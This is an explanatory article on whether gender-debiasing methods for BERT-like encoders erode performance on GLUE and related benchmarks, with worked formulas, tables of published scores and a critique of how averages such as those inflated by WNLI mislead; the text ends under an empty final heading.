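# Measuring whether bias mitigation erodes general language understanding: GLUE and SentEval as preservation checks

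## Why debiased encoders are re-tested on ordinary language tasks

A text encoder is a neural network that turns text into vectors, lists of numbers that other programs take as input. Encoders learn from large collections of human writing, and they pick up its stereotypes along with grammar and word meaning. For example, an encoder may place "nurse" closer to "woman" than to "man", and a program that uses its vectors to sort job applications may then treat men and women differently. Researchers have built many methods for weakening such associations, called debiasing or bias mitigation. These methods all alter a network in which the same numbers serve many purposes, so any of them may also damage unrelated abilities, such as telling whether one sentence follows from another.

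Researchers therefore run a preservation check, scoring the encoder on ordinary language tasks before and after debiasing. Most use GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of English tasks such as judging sentiment and recognising paraphrases. Some use SentEval, a suite of tests for sentence vectors.

### Encoders, fine-tuning and frozen vectors

Much of the work on debiasing encoders starts from BERT, a network Google released in 2018. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe its two stages of training, pretraining and fine-tuning.

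BERT is pretrained without human labels on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books, about 3.3 billion words in all. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it can predict hidden words from the words on either side. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random, replaces 80% of those with a blank and 10% with a random word piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network also learns to classify whether one sentence really followed another in the source. Neither task is of much use in itself, but the weights learned from them also produce vectors that reflect syntax and meaning. BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 12 layers and about 110 million weights, and it outputs a vector of 768 numbers for every word piece. Classifiers use the vector for a special marker at the start of each input as a summary of the whole input.

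Full fine-tuning adapts the encoder to one task by training all of its weights. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, a developer adds a small output layer on top of the summary vector (2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights for two labels) and trains it together with the encoder's 110 million existing weights on labelled reviews. Each task therefore ends up with its own altered copy of the encoder. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the training data of each GLUE task. They report that any result in their paper can be reproduced from the pretrained model within an hour on one of Google's specialised chips.

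A frozen-encoder evaluation leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. The experimenter runs each sentence through the encoder once, stores the vectors, and trains only a simple classifier on them. Devlin and colleagues tried a version of this for marking names of people, places and organisations, and got an F1 score (a measure that combines missed names and false alarms) of 96.1, against 96.4 with full fine-tuning. However, they used a two-layer recurrent network instead of a simple classifier, and gave it vectors from the top four layers. They also warn that BERT's summary vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence before fine-tuning. A frozen score therefore depends on which of the encoder's vectors the experimenter uses.

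A frozen-encoder score reflects what a simple classifier can get out of the vectors as they stand, whereas a score after full fine-tuning reflects how good a starting point the weights make. Fine-tuning can hide damage from debiasing because the further training may put back some of what was taken out.

### Why a better bias score can mean a worse model

Debiased encoders are re-tested on ordinary language tasks because the bias tests have a weakness. For StereoSet, a widely used bias test, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) paid crowd workers in the United States to write nearly 17,000 items about gender, profession, race and religion. Each item offers three ways of completing a context. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the stereotypical option is "soft", the anti-stereotypical option is "determined" and the unrelated option is "fish". The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of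 items on which a model gives the stereotypical option a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal score is 50, which means the model shows no overall preference for either.

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) point out that a model choosing at random between the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options gets, on average, a perfect stereotype score of 50 but is useless as a language model. A debiasing method could therefore improve the stereotype score simply by making the model worse.

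Nadeem and colleagues had built a partial safeguard into StereoSet. They also compute a language modelling score, LM, the percentage of cases in which a model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one, and combine the two scores into the idealised context association test, or ICAT:

ICAT = LM × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The fraction is 1 when SS is 50, and it drops to 0 when the model always picks the stereotype or always picks its opposite. The formula was chosen so that an ideal model would score 100, a fully biased one 0 and a random one 50. For the random model both LM and SS are 50, so ICAT is 50 × 50/50 = 50. BERT-base had an LM of 85.4 and an SS of 58.3 on the test set. The smaller of 58.3 and 100 − 58.3 is 41.7, so its ICAT is 85.4 × 41.7/50 = 71.2, well above the random model's 50 despite its moderate bias. RoBERTa-base, a BERT variant with revised pretraining, had the best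 stereotype score of the pretrained models on that test set, 50.5, but its LM was only 68.2, so its ICAT was 67.5, below BERT-base's.

ICAT builds in a trade-off between language modelling and stereotyping. If debiasing brought BERT-base to exactly 50 on SS while LM fell from 85.4 to 71.2, ICAT would stay the same, because the 8-point improvement in SS would offset the 14-point loss in LM. The three fixed points do not determine this trade-off, since many other formulas pass through them. ICAT also depends on how LM is calculated. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), on models stored at lower numerical precision, still uses the score but defines LM as the share of three-way choices that avoid the unrelated option. A random chooser then gets an LM of two thirds instead of one half, and the equivalent of an ICAT of 67 instead of 50.

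There is some evidence that this worry is justified. Meade and colleagues applied five gender debiasing methods to BERT and to GPT-2, an early text-generating model. On each model, the method that most improved the stereotype score also caused the largest loss in language modelling score, so ranking methods by stereotype score alone would have put the one that most damaged language modelling first. Both were projection methods. On BERT, INLP lowered the stereotype score from 60.3 to 57.3 and the language modelling score from 84.2 to 80.6. On GPT-2, Sent-Debias (SentenceDebias in the survey) lowered them from 62.7 to 56.1 and from 91.0 to 87.4. GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, more than doubled, from 30.2 to 65.5. Debiasing does not always cause such a loss, since Sent-Debias lowered BERT's stereotype score by almost a point without changing its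 language modelling score.

StereoSet's language modeling score (LM) is also easy to do well on. An encoder only has to rank "soft" or "determined" above "fish" in sentences about social groups, and it could still do that after losing the finer distinctions needed to tell a paraphrase from a sentence with a slightly different meaning. Computing the score also requires a working word-prediction layer, which some debiased encoders lack. Tasks such as those in GLUE cover more of what people use encoders for.

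### Methods that change the weights

A check should look for different things depending on how the debiasing method works. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) divides debiasing methods into those that change a model's weights and those that adjust only its outputs. This matters for testing because fine-tuning starts from the weights.

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) copies training sentences that contain a gendered word and replaces the word with its counterpart, so "the man who pioneered the church" gets a copy that reads "the woman who pioneered the church". In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) pretrained BERT from scratch on originals and copies together, and also continued training the public model on the copies alone. The continued training changed gender correlations more, but sometimes reversed them.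 Mechanical swaps can also make the model train on false or odd sentences. However, Meade and colleagues found that BERT predicted held-out Wikipedia text slightly better after CDA, and they suspect that the extra training on Wikipedia was the reason.

Dropout, a standard guard against overfitting, sets a random share of a network's internal signals to zero at each training step. BERT's default share is 10%. Webster and colleagues raised it to 15% for the attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the other words in the sentence, and to 20% for the hidden activations. They then trained BERT-large for another 100,000 steps, hypothesizing that the interruptions would weaken learned associations between words, including associations with gender. The method has the advantage of needing no word list, but it cannot distinguish the link between "nurse" and "she" from the link between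 "nurse" and "hospital". *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) likewise notes that a model under heavier dropout may fail to learn desirable associations.

Other methods retrain the encoder with a new objective. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, start from two word lists: attribute words such as "she" and "man", and target words such as occupations, which ought to be neutral. For each attribute word a they average its vectors over many sentences to get v(a). Their method, which later papers call Context-Debias, then penalises the squared product (v(a)ᵀE(t))², where E(t) is the vector of a target word in a sentence. The penalty is zero when the two vectors stand at right angles, so this is an orthogonality loss. A second term penalises the squared distance between each new vector and the vector that the original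 model gave, and the total is

L = 0.2 × (orthogonality loss) + 0.8 × (distance from the original)

The distance term helps preserve the original vectors during training, but only for sentences that contain attribute words. The same weights produce the vectors for all other text, and nothing directly keeps those vectors from changing.

*MABEL* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2022) uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of matching sentences together and pushes those of other sentences apart. The matching pairs are sentences where one follows from the other, along with gender-swapped copies. An alignment term penalises any difference between the similarity of a pair and that of its swapped copy, and an optional word-prediction term helps to retain knowledge about individual words. Training for sentence similarity risks rearranging the whole vector space at the expense of detail. A good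 GLUE score for MABEL may also partly reflect its training data, because some of the pairs come from MNLI, a GLUE task made up of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other.

GRADIEND edits the weights directly. For a sentence such as "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", Drechsel and Herbold compute the gradient for "she" and the gradient for "he". A gradient lists, for every weight, how a small change would affect the prediction. Subtracting one from the other cancels most of what has nothing to do with gender. A small auxiliary network learns to compress the gradient for the word that fits the context into a single number h, close to −1 for one gender and +1 for the other, and to decode h into the difference between the two gradients. The edit is then

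W̃ = W + α · dec(h)

where W stands for the original weights, dec(h) for the decoded change and α for the size of the step. Drechsel and Herbold tried 15 values of h with 16 values of α, and required among other things that language modelling stay close to the original model's. A larger α moves every affected weight further, including those that also do other work.

### Methods that change the vectors

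Projection leaves the encoder as it is and cuts something out of each vector that leaves it. Let the columns of a matrix V be directions that carry group information, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The debiased vector is

x' = x − VVᵀx

Here Vᵀx gives the component of x along each direction, VVᵀx is the part of x that lies in those directions, and the subtraction removes that part.

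The removal does no harm if useful information lies along directions perpendicular to the one removed, but directions can overlap. Suppose vectors have only two numbers and sentiment lies along the first, with a glowing review at (5, 0) and a scathing one at (−5, 0). Let the gender direction be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the sentiment direction. For the glowing review, vᵀx = 0.6 × 5 = 3. The part along v is 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), so x' = (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). A classifier that uses the first number now gets 3.2 instead of 5. The scathing review ends up at (−3.2, 2.4), so both reviews still fall on the correct side. Real vectors are noisy, though, and noise is more likely to push a review to the wrong side when the signal is 36% smaller.

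Retraining the classifier recovers part of the loss. The two projected reviews lie 4 units from the origin in opposite directions, so a classifier retrained to measure position along the line between them gets a signal of 4, compared with the original 5. If the sentiment and gender directions had been the same, projection would have moved both reviews to (0, 0), and no classifier could have told them apart.

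Projection methods differ in how they find V. In *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) present Sent-Debias. They collect natural sentences containing words such as "he" or "church", create versions with the counterpart words, and encode them all. They then find V using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. They subtract the projection onto V from every sentence's encoding, because sorting neutral sentences from gendered ones automatically is very hard. They acknowledge that this is a limitation, since gender is part of the meaning of a sentence like "she gave birth to me", and performance may suffer on a task with many such sentences.

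In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) use classifiers to find the directions to remove. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors, removes the direction that the classifier used, and repeats with a new classifier until prediction is no better than guessing the most common group. Each round on a two-way attribute removes one dimension. For BERT vectors of short biographies they used 300 classifiers, and 300 dimensions would be a large part of the 768 in BERT-base. They show that each projection is the "least harming" one because it changes distances between vectors least, but a projection that changes distances only slightly can still remove a direction that some task needs. With BERT frozen, accuracy at predicting a person's profession from the biography fell from 80.9% to 75.2% after INLP.

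Removing gender information does not always hurt. Ravfogel and colleagues found that static word vectors, which give each word one vector regardless of context, agreed better with human judgements of word similarity after INLP, with the correlation rising from 0.373 to 0.489. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) suggests that INLP may not need so many rounds. One well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did and left the remaining space more stable. Random projections after that one had much the same effect as INLP's later rounds. According to Drechsel and Herbold, LEACE, a later method in the same line, also aims for a more compact projection.

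FairFil places a small trained network, called a filter, after the encoder instead of a fixed projection. Like MABEL, it learns from a contrastive loss on gender-swapped sentences. A classifier that sees only the filter's output can't use any information the filter doesn't pass on. He et al. found that FairFil did poorly on tests that rely on word prediction, which they attribute to the lack of a word-prediction layer in its training.

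With output-side methods, the meaning of a later score depends on the order of the steps. Ravfogel and colleagues recommend training the network on the task first, then adding the projection, then freezing everything except the last layer and retraining that, so the encoder can't adapt to the projection. If a researcher adds the projection first and fine-tunes everything afterwards, the weights underneath can learn to encode useful information along directions that the projection leaves alone. Methods that change the weights offer less protection against such adaptation, since fine-tuning starts from the altered weights and can change them again. Self-Debias, the fifth method in the survey by Meade and colleagues, lowers the probability of words that a bias-encouraging prompt makes more likely. It changes neither weights nor vectors, so it produces no debiased encoder to test on GLUE.

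### The before-and-after score and its first uses

For each task the check comes down to one subtraction:

Δ = score after debiasing − score before

A Δ of −2 on a task scored by accuracy means the debiased encoder gets two more answers wrong in every hundred. Δ is meaningful only if the task data, metric and training recipe are the same for both the original and debiased encoders. Researchers often average Δ over several tasks, which is convenient but can hide losses on some tasks if scores on others improve.

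Some of the earliest checks of this kind on BERT are in the papers that introduced the debiasing methods. The table lists a selection of them, with all scores on a scale of 100.

| Source | Method and model | Task | Before | After | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Sent-Debias, BERT-base | SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 92.7 | 89.1 | −3.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | Sent-Debias, BERT-base | CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 57.6 | 55.4 | −2.2 |
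| Liang and colleagues | Sent-Debias, BERT-base | QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |
| Webster and colleagues | Dropout, BERT-large | Coreference (what a pronoun refers to) | 93 | 88 | −5 |
| Webster and colleagues | CDA, BERT-large | Coreference | 93 | 92 | −1 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Context-Debias, BERT-base | Mean of five GLUE tasks | 75.8 | 74.9 | −0.9 |
| Kaneko and Bollegala | Context-Debias, RoBERTa-base | Mean of five GLUE tasks | 80.6 | 68.7 | −11.9 |
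| Kaneko and Bollegala | Context-Debias, ELECTRA-small | Mean of five GLUE tasks | 72.0 | 73.6 | +1.6 |

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each of three GLUE tasks, re-estimated the gender directions in the fine-tuned model, removed them, and trained a linear classifier on the result. They describe the decreases as 1 to 3% and say in the caption to their results that debiasing does not hurt performance, although sentiment accuracy fell by 3.6 points. They offer two reasons to expect some loss. Judging grammar may depend on whether a pronoun fits its context, and removing the gender directions can obscure this. The labels in sentiment datasets also correlate with gender, so a classifier that had relied on the correlation loses a cue. If the second reason is right, part of a negative Δ would be an intended effect of debiasing.

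Webster and colleagues measured accuracy and gender correlations on the same tasks. For coreference, they kept the encoder frozen, and dropout clearly reduced accuracy. When they fine-tuned BERT to recognise professions in biographies, accuracy stayed at 87% with or without dropout or counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). They then varied how many layers were frozen on a task that rates how similar two sentences are. Accuracy held up when most layers could train, though it was somewhat unstable for the dropout model. When most layers were frozen, the dropout model became less accurate than the original, while the CDA model performed about as well. They conclude that dropout had removed some potentially useful features.

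That result suggests that a long fine-tuning run can hide damage to an encoder. To minimize the effect of task training on their comparison, Kaneko and Bollegala chose five GLUE tasks that they describe as small-scale. BERT's score barely changed after debiasing, while RoBERTa lost almost 12 points and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, lost about as much. Removing gender information cannot be the main cause of those two drops, because RoBERTa scored even lower, at 66.5, when Kaneko and Bollegala ran the procedure with randomly chosen words instead of the proper lists. They suspect that RoBERTa and ALBERT are more sensitive than BERT to further training of any kind.

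The apparent gain for ELECTRA, a small encoder with a different pretraining task, is equally doubtful. Four of its five scores fell, and the average rose only because its score on WNLI, a pronoun-resolution test, rose by 11.2 points. Kaneko and Bollegala call the WNLI change insignificant because the test has so few items.

By 2022, this check had an established form. He et al., for example, fine-tuned MABEL on eight GLUE tasks to see whether it had preserved general linguistic understanding, and reported SentEval results in an appendix.

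## How the GLUE check works and what it has shown

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets into a benchmark for language-understanding systems. It includes several tasks with very little training data, to reward systems that transfer knowledge between tasks. These small datasets matter a great deal for a preservation check because they count as much as the large ones in the average and their scores vary far more.

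### The nine tasks

GLUE's website scores predictions on the test sets and limits users to two submissions a day. Debiasing papers therefore usually report scores on the development sets, which are labelled examples that anyone can download and that aren't used for training.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training examples | Development examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,043 | Matthews correlation |
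| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | 872 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | 408 | Accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | 7,000 | 1,500 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora ask the same thing? | 364,000 | 40,430 | Accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | 19,647 | Accuracy |
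| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | 5,463 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | 2,500 | 277 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow once a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | 71 | Accuracy |

These invented examples illustrate the less obvious tasks. In MNLI, "She sold her car on Monday" implies "She once owned a car", contradicts "She has never owned a car", and neither implies nor contradicts "Her car was red". RTE has the same form but only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow". QNLI might pair the question "When did the bridge open?" with the sentence "The bridge cost four million dollars", which doesn't answer it. Wang and colleagues chose the QNLI pairs so that the sentence most similar to the question is often the wrong one. In STS-B, the model rates pairs such as "A man is playing a guitar" and "A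 man is playing an instrument" for similarity, and the score measures how closely its ratings track human ones. In WNLI, "The jug would not fit in the cupboard because it was too tall" implies "The jug was too tall" but not "The cupboard was too tall".

CoLA's metric needs some explanation because it moves much more than accuracy does. The Matthews correlation is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

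where TP counts grammatical sentences that the model accepts, TN ungrammatical ones that it rejects, FP ungrammatical ones that it accepts, and FN grammatical ones that it rejects. Uninformed guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1, which papers usually print as 100. Suppose a set has 70 grammatical and 30 ungrammatical sentences, and a model gets 63 of the first group and 15 of the second right. Its accuracy is 78% and its MCC is 44. If it then catches only 10 of the ungrammatical sentences, accuracy drops by 5 points, to 73%, but MCC drops by 16, to 28.

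F1 behaves in the opposite way on MRPC. It combines precision (the share of pairs labeled as paraphrases that really are) with recall (the share of real paraphrases the model finds). Since 68% of MRPC pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 68 but an F1 of 81. For the same model, a paper that reports F1 on MRPC will therefore tend to show a higher number than one that reports accuracy.

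WNLI differs from the other GLUE tasks because its training and development sets share some sentences but with opposite labels, so a model that memorises the training examples will get the matching development examples wrong. Wang and colleagues' baseline systems scored from 9.9 to 60.6 on the development set. On the test set, none of them beat the 65.1 that comes from always giving the most common answer.

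Wang and colleagues also wrote a diagnostic set of about 1,100 labelled examples, each tagged with the linguistic phenomena it involves, such as double negation or coreference. They intended it for error analysis, not as a benchmark. Comparing performance on the coreference examples before and after debiasing would be an obvious way to test a method that alters gender information, but the GLUE results in the debiasing comparisons below cover only the main tasks.

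### From an encoder to one number

The usual run goes as follows.

1. Load the debiased encoder, discard its word-prediction layer and add a new output layer with random weights. The new layer has three outputs for MNLI, one for STS-B (where the model predicts a number) and two for every other task.
2. Train all the weights on the task's training set. For tasks with two sentences, both go into the encoder together as a single input.
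3. Score the result on the development set.
4. Go back to the original debiased encoder and repeat for the next task.
5. Average the task scores, and compare the average with that of the base model after the same procedure.

Meade et al. trained for three epochs (passes over the training data), with inputs of up to 128 word pieces, 32 examples per update and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which sets how far each update moves the weights. They report means over three training runs. He et al. used the same settings but trained for five epochs on MRPC.

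With these settings, the amount of retraining varies widely between tasks. MNLI's 393,000 examples give about 37,000 updates, RTE's 2,500 give about 230, and WNLI's 634 give about 60. An encoder damaged by debiasing therefore has far more chance to recover on MNLI than on RTE.

Sent-Debias and FairFil both work on the encoder's output. He and colleagues subtracted Sent-Debias's gender directions directly after encoding and kept the weights of FairFil's trained filter fixed.

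GLUE's official overall score is the unweighted mean of the task scores, and a task with two metrics is scored by their mean. Because every task counts equally regardless of size, one WNLI answer changes the overall score as much as about 277 MNLI answers do.

### Four methods on four models

In the most extensive of the early comparisons, Meade and colleagues applied four gender debiasing methods to each of BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, then fine-tuned the resulting models on all nine GLUE tasks. They did not run GLUE on the models they debiased for race or religion. The table shows their average scores for BERT and GPT-2. The last column gives the average without WNLI, calculated from the per-task scores in their appendix.

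| Model | GLUE average | Change | Change without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.74 | | |
| + CDA | 77.52 | −0.22 | +0.45 |
| + Dropout | 76.28 | −1.46 | −0.83 |
| + INLP | 76.76 | −0.99 | +0.24 |
| + SentenceDebias | 77.81 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| GPT-2 | 73.01 | | |
| + CDA | 74.21 | +1.20 | +1.47 |
| + Dropout | 73.16 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| + INLP | 73.06 | +0.05 | +0.29 |
| + SentenceDebias | 72.63 | −0.38 | +0.16 |

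Meade and colleagues conclude that debiasing has little effect on a model's ability to learn these tasks. With one exception, the per-task scores support that conclusion more strongly than the averages do. Three of the four losses in the table become gains when WNLI is left out.

INLP on BERT is the clearest case. Its WNLI score fell from 43.66 to 32.86. This 10.80-point fall lowers the nine-task average by 1.20, which is more than the entire loss. The fall is hard to attribute to lost understanding. A model that gives the same answer to all 71 development items gets either 40 right (56.34%) or 31 right (43.66%), so plain BERT was doing no better than a constant answer. To score well below that, a model probably has to learn something from the training items that leads to wrong answers on the development items, so INLP's lower score may mean only that it memorised more of the training items.

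The exception is dropout. On BERT, its CoLA score fell from 55.89 to 49.83, which accounts for nearly all of the loss that remains without WNLI. RoBERTa's CoLA score fell by almost the same amount, from 57.61 to 51.60. ALBERT did much worse, with CoLA falling from 55.51 to 12.37, RTE from 71.36 to 56.56, and the average by 5.66 points. Without WNLI, where the score happened to rise, the average would have fallen by 7.48. ALBERT's CoLA score is a mean of three runs, so one or two failed runs could account for much of the fall. Still, dropout had the largest average loss of the four methods on all three encoders. CoLA also fell more than any other task on RoBERTa and ALBERT, and only WNLI fell further on BERT, so the loss looks like a real effect of the method rather than chance.

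The biggest gain also comes mostly from CoLA. GPT-2's CoLA score rose from 29.10 to 37.57 after CDA, which is 8.47 of the 10.82 points the model gained in total across all nine tasks. CDA involved 2,000 extra training steps on Wikipedia text, which may have helped, but the dropout version of GPT-2 had the same number of extra steps and gained only 1.38 points on CoLA.

### Two small tasks behind a large loss

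He et al. compared MABEL with three earlier debiasing methods on BERT-base. They left out WNLI and averaged scores on the other eight GLUE tasks, using accuracy for MRPC and QQP and the Spearman correlation for STS-B. BERT averaged 81.8, Sent-Debias and Context-Debias both 79.4, FairFil 80.9 and MABEL 82.0. BERT with ordinary training on inference data and no debiasing averaged 82.1. They describe the losses of the earlier methods as minimal.

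Context-Debias's average shows how such a loss can arise.

| Task | BERT | Context-Debias | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 56.5 | 55.2 | −1.3 |
| SST-2 | 92.3 | 92.0 | −0.3 |
| MRPC | 85.3 | 77.5 | −7.8 |
| QQP | 90.7 | 90.7 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | 84.3 | 84.6 | +0.3 |
| QNLI | 92.2 | 89.9 | −2.3 |
| RTE | 65.0 | 57.0 | −8.0 |
| STS-B | 88.2 | 88.1 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 654.5 | 635.0 | −19.5 |
| Sum ÷ 8 | 81.8 | 79.4 | −2.4 |

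MRPC and RTE, the two smallest of the eight tasks, account for 15.8 of the 19.5 points Context-Debias lost. Those losses amount to about 32 more wrong answers on MRPC's 408 development examples and 22 more on RTE's 277. On MNLI, which has far more examples, Context-Debias did slightly better than BERT. MRPC and RTE also account for 6.5 of the 7.4 points FairFil lost.

Part of this loss may be chance, because small development sets give noisy scores. But small training sets also give an encoder less opportunity to relearn what it has lost, so real damage may be easiest to see on these tasks. The averages alone can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

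An older baseline helps show how serious the loss would be if it is real. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on each task separately, starting from fixed word vectors instead of a pretrained encoder. The best of its three runs scored 77.9 on MRPC and 58.5 on RTE, slightly above Context-Debias's 77.5 and 57.0. The debiased BERT therefore had no measurable advantage on these two tasks over a network without BERT's pretraining. The recurrent network's average, calculated as in the table, is about 67.8, or 14 points below BERT's, so a loss of 2.4 points is roughly a sixth of that gap. Calling Context-Debias's loss "minimal" therefore seems too generous.

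The baseline also shows that scores on some tasks have little room to fall. The recurrent network scored 87.5 on SST-2, only about 5 points below BERT, but 17.6 on CoLA, almost 40 points below. An encoder could therefore lose most of what it learned in pretraining and still get a respectable sentiment score.

Sent-Debias's average of 79.4 is probably wrong. He and colleagues report QQP results as accuracy followed by F1, and accuracy is about 3 points higher than F1 for every other model. They list BERT at 90.7 and 87.5 but Sent-Debias at 87.5 and 90.7. Most QQP pairs are not duplicates, which tends to push F1 below accuracy, so the two Sent-Debias numbers look transposed. If so, its accuracy is 90.7 and its average should be about 79.8.

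Even after that correction, Sent-Debias loses 2.0 points in this comparison, while Meade and colleagues found a gain of 0.07 for the same method on the same base model. The difference is largest on CoLA, where one team found a loss of 6.0 points and the other a gain of 0.5. The two teams estimated the gender directions differently. Meade and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia and averaged the vectors of all the word pieces in each sentence, whereas He and colleagues used the original Sent-Debias code and data, which include film reviews and Reddit posts. It isn't clear that this explains the gap, but it does mean that a GLUE result applies to a particular implementation, not to a method in general.

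### Why plain BERT has three different averages

The check is still in use, and a recent example shows how far apart published baselines can be. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HEIMAT, a method that uses prompts about jobs, hobbies and character traits to find which group words a model associates with them. The method then builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group word, and trains the model to make the same predictions for every prompt in a set. On BERT, this lowered the StereoSet gender score from 60.28 to 52.67, close to the ideal of 50, while the GLUE average went from 79.24 to 79.09.

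That baseline of 79.24 is 1.5 points higher than the one in the survey by Meade and colleagues and about 2.6 points lower than the one in MABEL's comparison, although all three are scores for BERT-base before any debiasing.

| Source | Tasks | MRPC metric | QQP metric | BERT's average | Average without WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meade and colleagues | 9 | F1 | Accuracy | 77.74 | 82.00 |
| Lan and colleagues | 9 | F1 | F1 | 79.24 | 82.11 |
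| He and colleagues | 8 | Accuracy | Accuracy | 81.8 | 81.8 |

WNLI explains almost all of the spread. Lan and colleagues report a WNLI score of 56.34 for BERT, and Meade and colleagues report 43.66. These are the two scores a model can get by giving the same answer to every example. The 12.68-point difference, spread over nine tasks, accounts for 1.41 points of the 1.50-point gap between their averages. The average from He and colleagues is higher because it leaves out WNLI. Without WNLI, all three averages are within about 0.3 points of each other.

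The choice of metric accounts for some of the rest. If He and colleagues had used F1 for MRPC, BERT's average would have been 82.3 instead of 81.8. Using F1 for QQP as well would then have lowered it by 0.4. None of the three papers follows GLUE's official rule of averaging accuracy and F1 on these tasks. The training recipes may also differ. Lan and colleagues give a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 8 examples per update for all their experiments, while the other two papers give 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 32.

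So MABEL's score of 82.0 is not evidence that it preserves more language understanding than HEIMAT, which scored 79.09. Even within one paper, the change from the base model can depend on WNLI. Lan and colleagues report that ALBERT's average rose from 78.42 to 79.67 after HEIMAT. Its WNLI score rose from 39.44 to 53.28, while its average over the other eight tasks fell by 0.3 points, with the largest loss on RTE.

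WNLI also changes the ranking of methods in that paper. With WNLI included, HEIMAT has the highest BERT average of the seven methods. Auto-Debias, an earlier method that searches automatically for prompts that bring out bias, has the lowest, 77.42, because it scored only 40.85 on WNLI. Without WNLI, INLP has the highest average, 82.07, and Auto-Debias's 82.00 is just above HEIMAT's 81.95, but these three are so close that their order probably means nothing. Dropout has the lowest average without WNLI, 80.70, again because of CoLA, where it scored 50.87 compared with BERT's 56.78. That loss of 5.9 points is close to the 6.1 that Meade and colleagues found for dropout on BERT, which makes it one of the more consistent results in this literature.

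Lan and colleagues ran a similar check in French, using a benchmark called FLUE. The average score went from 89.05 to 89.18 for CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, and from 78.30 to 78.19 for the smaller FrALBERT.

### When word prediction fails and GLUE holds up

Debiasing may change a model's other abilities even when its GLUE average stays stable. In *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025) retrained three encoders (DistilBERT, BERT-base and BERT-large) so that their predictions for each profession matched either a 50–50 gender ratio or the real ratio in US labour statistics. They report that GLUE scores stayed consistent for all three.

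Shrestha and Srinivasan also measured how well each model predicts hidden words, using a loss that is lower when the model gives the correct word a higher probability. Training towards a 50–50 ratio raised BERT-base's loss by 2 to 5%, depending on the text, and BERT-large's by 11 to 15%. Training BERT-large towards the real ratios raised its loss by more than 50%, but adding word prediction to the training objective reduced the increase to between 21 and 28%. They report that GLUE performance held up in this version too.

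A much more extreme case comes from their comparison with AttenD, an older method that evens out the attention weights on paired words such as "he" and "she". After AttenD, BERT-base's loss on one of the test texts rose from 0.474 to 10.8. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 30,500 word pieces in BERT's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.3, so the debiased model predicted words slightly worse than random guessing would. Yet the developers of AttenD had reported that it maintained GLUE performance. The two results come from separately trained models, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison.

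Such a contrast is possible because the GLUE procedure discards the word-prediction layer before training starts. If debiasing shifts the encoder's vectors, the old layer may no longer fit them even though they still hold the same information, but a new output layer can adapt. When He and colleagues trained MABEL without its word-prediction term, its StereoSet language modelling score fell from 84.6 to 55.8. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the retrained encoder and the original layer. FairFil's language modelling score was 44.9, below the 50 expected from random choices, although its GLUE average was 0.9 points below BERT's.

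A mismatch can't explain every case, though. When Meade and colleagues applied CDA to ALBERT, they trained the model on word prediction itself, so the layer could adjust to changes in the encoder. ALBERT's language modelling score still fell from 89.8 to 77.1, while its GLUE average fell by only 1.0. SentenceDebias more than doubled GPT-2's perplexity but lowered its GLUE score by only 0.4 points, all of them from WNLI. A good GLUE result therefore supports using the debiased model as a starting point for classification, but it is poor evidence that the model can still predict words.

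### Where GLUE stands now

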